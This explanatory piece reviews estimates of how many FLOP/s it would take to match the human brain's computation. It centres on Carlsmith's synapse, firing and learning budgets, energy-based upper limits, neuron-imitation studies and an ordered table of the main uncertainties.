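For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of entities to simulate by the FLOPs per entity and the number of time-steps per second. The results range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. AI Impacts lists the three levels that the workshop's participants considered most plausible, with the earliest year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing power for each.

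| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year, commodity computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Spikes and their effects at synapses | 1e18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 1e22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals | 1e25 | 2087 | 2044 |

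The figure for a spiking network may contain an error. Carlsmith notes that it seems inconsistent with the method used for the rest of the table. That method would multiply 1e15 entities by 10 FLOPs per entity and 1,000 time-steps per second, which gives 1e19, ten times the published figure. Both numbers are far above most synapse-based estimates, largely because the model updates every entity a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived.

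The workshop's informal poll asked participants how much detail an emulation would need, and the consensus was a level between a spiking network and the metabolome. Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s for that range, but the participants did not vote on those numbers. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. Sandberg and Bostrom name only 13 participants, including Merkle and Freitas, who had published their own estimates.

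### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, which is less demanding than emulating the brain. He separately estimates the computation needed for the effect of a spike at a synapse, for the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and for learning.

The lower estimate allows one FLOP for each spike at a synapse, which covers adding the synaptic weight. Artificial neural networks usually use two FLOPs per input, but researchers often compare such an input to a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey, so each spike should need fewer than two. High precision also seems unnecessary. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and another source puts the precision of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

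A single addition leaves out the randomness of neurotransmitter release. Carlsmith expects that including it would take little computation, since the probabilities seem to follow a simple distribution. However, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways. The addition also treats the effect of a spike as instantaneous, although channels in the receiving cell open and close over some milliseconds. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per spike to model this opening and closing, while two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise it with little computation or ignore it.

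Carlsmith's upper budget of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything Carlsmith has missed. He doesn't derive the size of the margin.

Working out when neurons fire can take as much computation as handling the spikes that arrive at synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold, but each synapse receives a spike only about once a second or less, while a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The number of neuron updates per second can therefore roughly equal the number of spikes arriving at synapses.

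The computing power needed depends on the neuron model. The simplest model Carlsmith considers uses one basic operation every 10 milliseconds, or 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A model by Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOPs every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million per second. For 1e11 neurons, the three models need about 1e13, 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers Izhikevich's model a decent default and the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than the task requires.

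Some of the changes involved in learning are too slow to require much computation. In adult mice, for example, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Changes in synaptic weights can be much faster. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, takes about as much computation again as running the network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation required by 2 to 30.

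Several experts were sympathetic to allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, and Carlsmith allows at most 100. He calls this allowance one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method, since neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

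| Part of the budget | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses | 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e17 FLOP/s |
| Firing decisions | 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e17 FLOP/s |
| Learning | below 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e17 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith adds nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, because most of them are slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes at synapses. The three high figures add up to 3e17, but he rounds the total to 1e17 because he thinks the inputs are too arbitrary for a factor of three to matter.

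The close match between the three rows is not evidence that the range is right because, as Carlsmith says, he did not analyse the rows independently. He began with one FLOP per synaptic event, then observed that an allowance 10 to 100 times larger would cover various complications. The range is best read as a simple model with a margin of two orders of magnitude.

### His probabilities

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance, given suitable software. He puts the chance that this would take more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

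The second judgement rests largely on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3e-21 joules of heat, so 20 watts allows at most about 7e21 erasures per second. If replacing each erasure took no more than one FLOP, 7e21 FLOP/s would be enough. This isn't a strict limit, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits. Carlsmith is more persuaded by how inefficient the brain actually is. It uses at most about 2e20 molecules of ATP per second, and Paul Christiano was very confident that it would need at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP. That would put the requirement at most at about 2e19 FLOP/s.

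Carlsmith also gives probabilities for the narrower question of how many FLOP/s a model would need if it had a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% |
| Above 1e21 | 5% |

These probabilities add up to 45% below 1e15, so the median is slightly above that, in line with Carlsmith's stated best guess of around 1e15. They also give a 25% chance that such a model would need more than 1e17, the top of his main range. A model that didn't represent every neuron and synapse might need much less, and Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that a model doesn't need to represent them all.

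### Forecasts based on the figures

Moravec used his estimate to predict when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. He plotted the falling cost of computing and, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, concluded that a $10,000 computer would perform 1e13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. His hardware forecast was good and, if anything, cautious, since by 2020 the V100 offered ten times that speed for the same price, which was also enough for his later figure.

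Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 2019 for a spiking network, which they based on the trend in supercomputers, was too early. At the V100's price, 1e18 FLOP/s would have cost about $100 million in 2020, a hundred times the budget they assumed.

Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised that someone would have to create the software too, but Moravec argued that computing power set the pace of AI progress. Carlsmith was more cautious. He thought computers available in 2020 could probably already perform enough FLOP/s, but stressed that this did not mean AI as capable as the brain would arrive soon.

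Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his work to investigate when it will be feasible to train various kinds of AI system. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system because it involves running the system many times. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, needs about 1e10 FLOPs for each image but took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as many. In this kind of forecast, the brain estimate helps to estimate the computation needed to run the system, and further assumptions about training determine the total. If the amount of training stays the same, a tenfold error in the brain estimate produces a tenfold error in the training computation.

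## How much does the estimate change when the assumptions change?

A tenfold error in either the synapse count or the average firing rate changes the estimated number of synaptic events per second tenfold. The table combines the low and high ends of the usual range of synapse counts with four firing rates, the highest of which is the 100 Hz that Bostrom and Adams assumed.

| Synapses | 0.1 Hz | 1 Hz | 10 Hz | 100 Hz |
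|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e15 (doubtful) | 1e16 (doubtful) |
| 1e15 | 1e14 | 1e15 (doubtful) | 1e16 (doubtful) | 1e17 (doubtful) |

The rates of 10 and 100 Hz are doubtful because Lennie's energy argument implies an average below 1 Hz. Carlsmith notes that an average of 10 Hz would require Lennie to be wrong by one to two orders of magnitude. The combination of 1e15 synapses and 1 Hz is doubtful because a spike uses more energy when it reaches more synapses.

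### How likely are the extremes?

The lowest and highest counts in Carlsmith's range, 1e13 and 1e15, each require both the number of synapses and the firing rate to be at an extreme. To see how much this matters, suppose the two inputs are independent and each is log-uniform over his range. The number of synapses is then as likely to be between 1e14 and 2e14 as between 5e14 and 1e15, because both intervals span a factor of two.

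If the synapse count is 10^(14 + u) and the firing rate is 10^(−1 + v) per second, the event count is 10^(13 + u + v) per second. Here u and v are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The median of u + v is 1, so the median event count is 1e14 per second. For any x from 0 to 1, the probability that u + v is below x is x²/2. This probability is 10% when x = 0.447, so there is a 10% chance that the count is below 10^13.447, or 2.8e13. By symmetry, there is a 10% chance that it is above 10^14.553, or 3.6e14. The middle 80% of the distribution therefore spans a factor of 13, compared with a factor of 100 for the full range.

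The result depends on the assumption that synapse counts and firing rates are independent. If high synapse counts always went with high firing rates, the middle 80% of estimates would widen to a range of 1.6e13 to 6.3e14. If high counts always went with low rates, so that v = 1 − u, every estimate would be 1e14.

Because the brain's energy is limited, the real relationship is closer to the second case. Carlsmith suggests that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with higher average firing rates, and this can be roughly checked with Lennie's figures. Lennie allows 2.2e9 ATP molecules for each spike. For a neuron with 17,500 synapses, the calculation assumes that 1.2e9 of these are used for the spike's effects at the synapses, or about 69,000 per synapse, and that the use of the other 1.0e9 does not depend on the number of synapses. In Lennie's budget, each neocortical neuron has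 about 3.4e8 molecules per second for spikes.

| Synapses per neuron | ATP molecules per spike | Affordable firing rate | Synaptic events per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 1.1e9 | 0.31 Hz | 530 |
| 9,500 | 1.7e9 | 0.21 Hz | 2,000 |
| 17,500 | 2.2e9 | 0.16 Hz | 2,700 |
| 175,000 | 1.3e10 | 0.03 Hz | 4,600 |

A hundredfold increase in synapses raises the event count only about ninefold. The energy available for spikes limits a neuron to about 5,000 events per second, however many synapses it has, or about 1e14 per second for the whole neocortex. With 1e15 synapses in the neocortex, neurons could fire at only about 0.07 Hz. These limits rise and fall with the available energy, and estimating that energy is the least certain step in Lennie's argument. But if the argument is roughly right, an error in the synapse count matters less than simply multiplying synapses by firing rate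 suggests.

### Counting events or time-steps

A simulation that updates each of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses once per millisecond makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, whatever the firing rate. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, a spike reaches a given synapse in only one of every 1,000 to 10,000 time-steps, so counting updates instead of spikes arriving at synapses raises the total by the same factor. Carlsmith counts spikes arriving at synapses, and acknowledges that this choice strongly affects his estimate.

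Shorter time-steps raise the total further. Carlsmith cites a study in which simulations of simple spiking neurons needed steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how the network synchronised. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses steps of 1 millisecond in his simulations, which can perform tasks such as recognising numbers. Some neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds. Updating every human synapse every 10 microseconds would take 1e19 to 1e20 updates per second, although few circuits may need such precision.

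A program can skip an idle synapse if it can work out later what happened in the meantime. If the synaptic weight stays fixed between spikes, there is nothing to update. If some quantity decays exponentially with time constant τ, a value of x just after a spike becomes x × e^(−t/τ) after a time t. This takes one calculation, whether t is a millisecond or a minute. Many simple learning rules use decaying traces like this to record how recently each of the two connected neurons fired. The program then has to update the synapse only when either neuron fires. If they fire at similar rates, that is roughly twice as many updates as when only the sending neuron's spikes count.

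The shortcut fails when a learning rule depends on something that keeps changing between spikes, such as the local voltage or calcium concentration, and no formula gives the combined effect of those changes. The program must then compute them step by step. Carlsmith adds that a synapse may have internal variables that need frequent updates even if its weight rarely changes. If a learning rule takes 10 FLOPs per synapse per millisecond, learning alone requires 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s.

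### One FLOP per synapse per second, or a thousand?

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, and davidad (David A. Dalrymple), one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, both assume 1e14 synapses but disagree about how much computation each synapse needs for learning. Byrnes guesses an average of about 1 FLOP per second, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain. Davidad's figure is about 1,000 FLOP per second, which gives 1e17. At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, this works out to 1 to 10 FLOPs per synaptic event for Byrnes and 1,000 to 10,000 for davidad.

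Davidad starts from spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a form of learning in which a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the order and spacing of spikes in the two neurons it connects. He says this process has complex dynamics on a scale of about 10 milliseconds, and that chemical networks inside the cell may also adjust the synapse's weight and other properties. He therefore treats each small compartment of the neuron as a system of about ten variables that interact in complicated ways and update about 100 times a second, which gives about 1,000 variable updates per second. People often leave such processes out because they are too slow to affect how a neuron responds to its current input, but davidad points out that they can still matter for learning. His figure would be much lower for a brain that only used what it had already learned.

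Davidad is right that a slow process can matter for learning, but slow processes also need fewer updates. According to work by Bhalla that Carlsmith cites, various kinds of chemical computation in synapses take seconds. If one of davidad's ten variables needed 100 updates a second and the other nine needed one each, the total would be 109 updates a second instead of 1,000. But his figure allows only one FLOP per update, and complicated interactions would probably take more. There is no agreed model of how the brain learns, so both his figure and Byrnes's are little more than informed guesses.

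### Do synapses account for most of the computation?

Neurons may take a lot of computation to model even if synapses take little. Neuron updates can be about as numerous as synaptic events, so the total also depends on how complicated each neuron update is, and dendrites could make each one very complicated.

The simplest neuron models add all inputs together in one place. Real dendrites can process groups of inputs separately and can produce their own spikes. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

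Carlsmith gives an example of why nonlinear operations in dendrites might add little computation. A neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each nonlinear operation, such as checking whether a total has passed a threshold, takes 10. If the neuron adds all its inputs in one place and applies one nonlinear operation, it uses 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies one more, the total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these operations than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

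But the example assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time-step. If it instead adds an input only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike a second, it adds about one input per millisecond. The simple neuron then needs 1 FLOP for the addition and 10 for the threshold, or 11 per millisecond. A neuron with 100 branches, each recalculated every millisecond, needs about 1,100. As Carlsmith acknowledges, dendrites could therefore increase an event-based estimate a hundredfold or more. A program could avoid much of this increase by recalculating only the branches where something has changed.

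Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, raise a similar problem because a model may have to update them at every time-step. With 1-millisecond steps and chemical synapses that receive one spike a second, electrical synapses would dominate the estimate unless they were at least a thousand times rarer than chemical ones. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat their role as minor. He is less worried about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They are about as numerous as neurons, so if each needed as much computation as a neuron, they would roughly double the part of the estimate that covers neurons.

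### Imitating one cortical neuron

Work by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, which Carlsmith discusses, suggests that imitating a single neuron might take a lot of computation. They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. It scored 0.991 at distinguishing milliseconds with a spike from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

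Carlsmith estimates the computation from the size of the network:

- first layer = 1,278 inputs × 35 time-steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million multiplications
- other six layers = 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiplications

He rounds the sum to 10 million multiplications per millisecond. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so one neuron takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, and 1e11 neurons take about 2e21 FLOP/s. That is 20,000 times the top of his main range. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a synapse's effect depend on the local voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

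Carlsmith takes the result seriously but gives three reasons for not relying on it. It was a single study, unpublished when he wrote. The network had to predict the voltage and every spike very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. And a smaller network might do the same job, as Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested. He also points out that a system may take a large network to predict without being able to do everything that network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

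The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt the figure of 2e21 FLOP/s, which is 100 times the upper limit implied by Christiano's energy argument. The figure probably reflects the network's inefficiency more than the neuron itself.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) links to its data and code and to a script that reproduces the main result, which makes it easy for others to look for a smaller model. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues used the same data to train a model whose design is closer to a neuron's, described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades over a few milliseconds. A small network combines these traces and stores the results in about 20 memory units, which fade at different speeds. Because the memory units carry a summary of past inputs forward, the model doesn't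 have to process those inputs again at every step, as the seven-layer network does.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Spike prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | at least 0.991 |
| Expressive leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | at least 0.991 |
| The same, with inputs first summed by branch | 8,104 | at least 0.991 |
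| Simple neuron with one weight per input | 1,280 | 0.912 |

Spieler and colleagues cut the number of parameters more than a thousandfold. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, their 8,104-parameter model needs about 1.6e7 FLOP/s per neuron. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 1.6e18 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the larger network but still 16 times the top of his range. This total is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells with only a few inputs. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex gives 2.6e17 FLOP/s.

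The simple neuron's poor score suggests that adding up weighted inputs isn't enough to predict this cell's spikes precisely. However, all these models imitate a simulation, and nobody knows how faithful it is. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith there is no reliable way to measure how a real neuron turns a full pattern of synaptic inputs into spikes.

### Why the count may be too high

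All these calculations assume that a model must represent every neuron and synapse separately. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable because one noisy neuron can't do so reliably. Digital hardware doesn't have this problem, so a digital model may not have to include each of those neurons.

Recordings give this idea some support. Wärnberg and Kumar, whom Carlsmith cites, report that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If a model could use those variables directly, it would need hundreds of times fewer units. But experimenters usually give animals very simple tasks, and the same network might use more variables in harder ones. Calculating how the ten variables change could also take more computation than updating ten neurons. Carlsmith thinks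 the reduction could be large but doesn't estimate its size.

Byrnes makes a similar argument about memory. If ten neighbouring synapses on a dendrite only have an effect when they act together, they amount to one connection. Neighbouring groups of neurons may also duplicate each other's work. He guesses that counting synapses overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Leaving out whole regions would lower the estimate less. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some people born without one have reportedly had only mild intellectual impairment, although others are severely affected. Excluding it would cut an estimate based on neuron counts to about a fifth, but would hardly change one based on synapse counts, because most of its neurons have so few synapses. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum because some of the brain's tasks probably depend on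 it.

Counting the wrong parts can cause a large error, as the V100 chip shows. It has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high, since the chip performs only 1e14. Much of the gap exists because a single arithmetic operation uses thousands of transistors. Carlsmith cites more than 20,000 for one 32-bit multiplication. He also describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor. The original chip ran at about 1 million ticks a second, but the simulation ran at only about 1,000, on a computer that ran at about 1 billion.

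Dividing the brain estimate by 200,000 would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or an arithmetic unit. The estimate could also be too low if a synapse does more than the model assumes. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing overall, though he notes that it is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

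### The uncertainties in order of size

| Assumption | Alternatives | Difference in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| How closely to imitate each neuron | Izhikevich's model or the seven-layer network | 6 (3 with the 8,104-parameter model) |
| Which parts of the brain to treat as basic units | Groups of neurons or single synapses | Unknown (5 in the V100 example) |
| What to count at synapses | Spikes or 1-millisecond updates | 3 to 4 |
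| Computation for learning | Byrnes's figure or davidad's | 3 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 or 100 | 2 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 or 1 Hz | 1 (2 if 10 Hz is possible) |
| Number of synapses | 1e14 or 1e15 | 1, probably less |

The table leaves out the difference between the plain and the synapse-weighted firing rate because nobody has measured it for the whole brain. In the invented network of 1,000 neurons, the two rates differed by nearly one order of magnitude.

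The differences overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total uncertainty. For example, davidad's figure already includes updating synapses between spikes. Of the large uncertainties, more detailed neurons, millisecond updates and davidad's learning model would all raise Carlsmith's central estimate of about 1e15 FLOP/s, while treating groups of neurons as single units would probably lower it.
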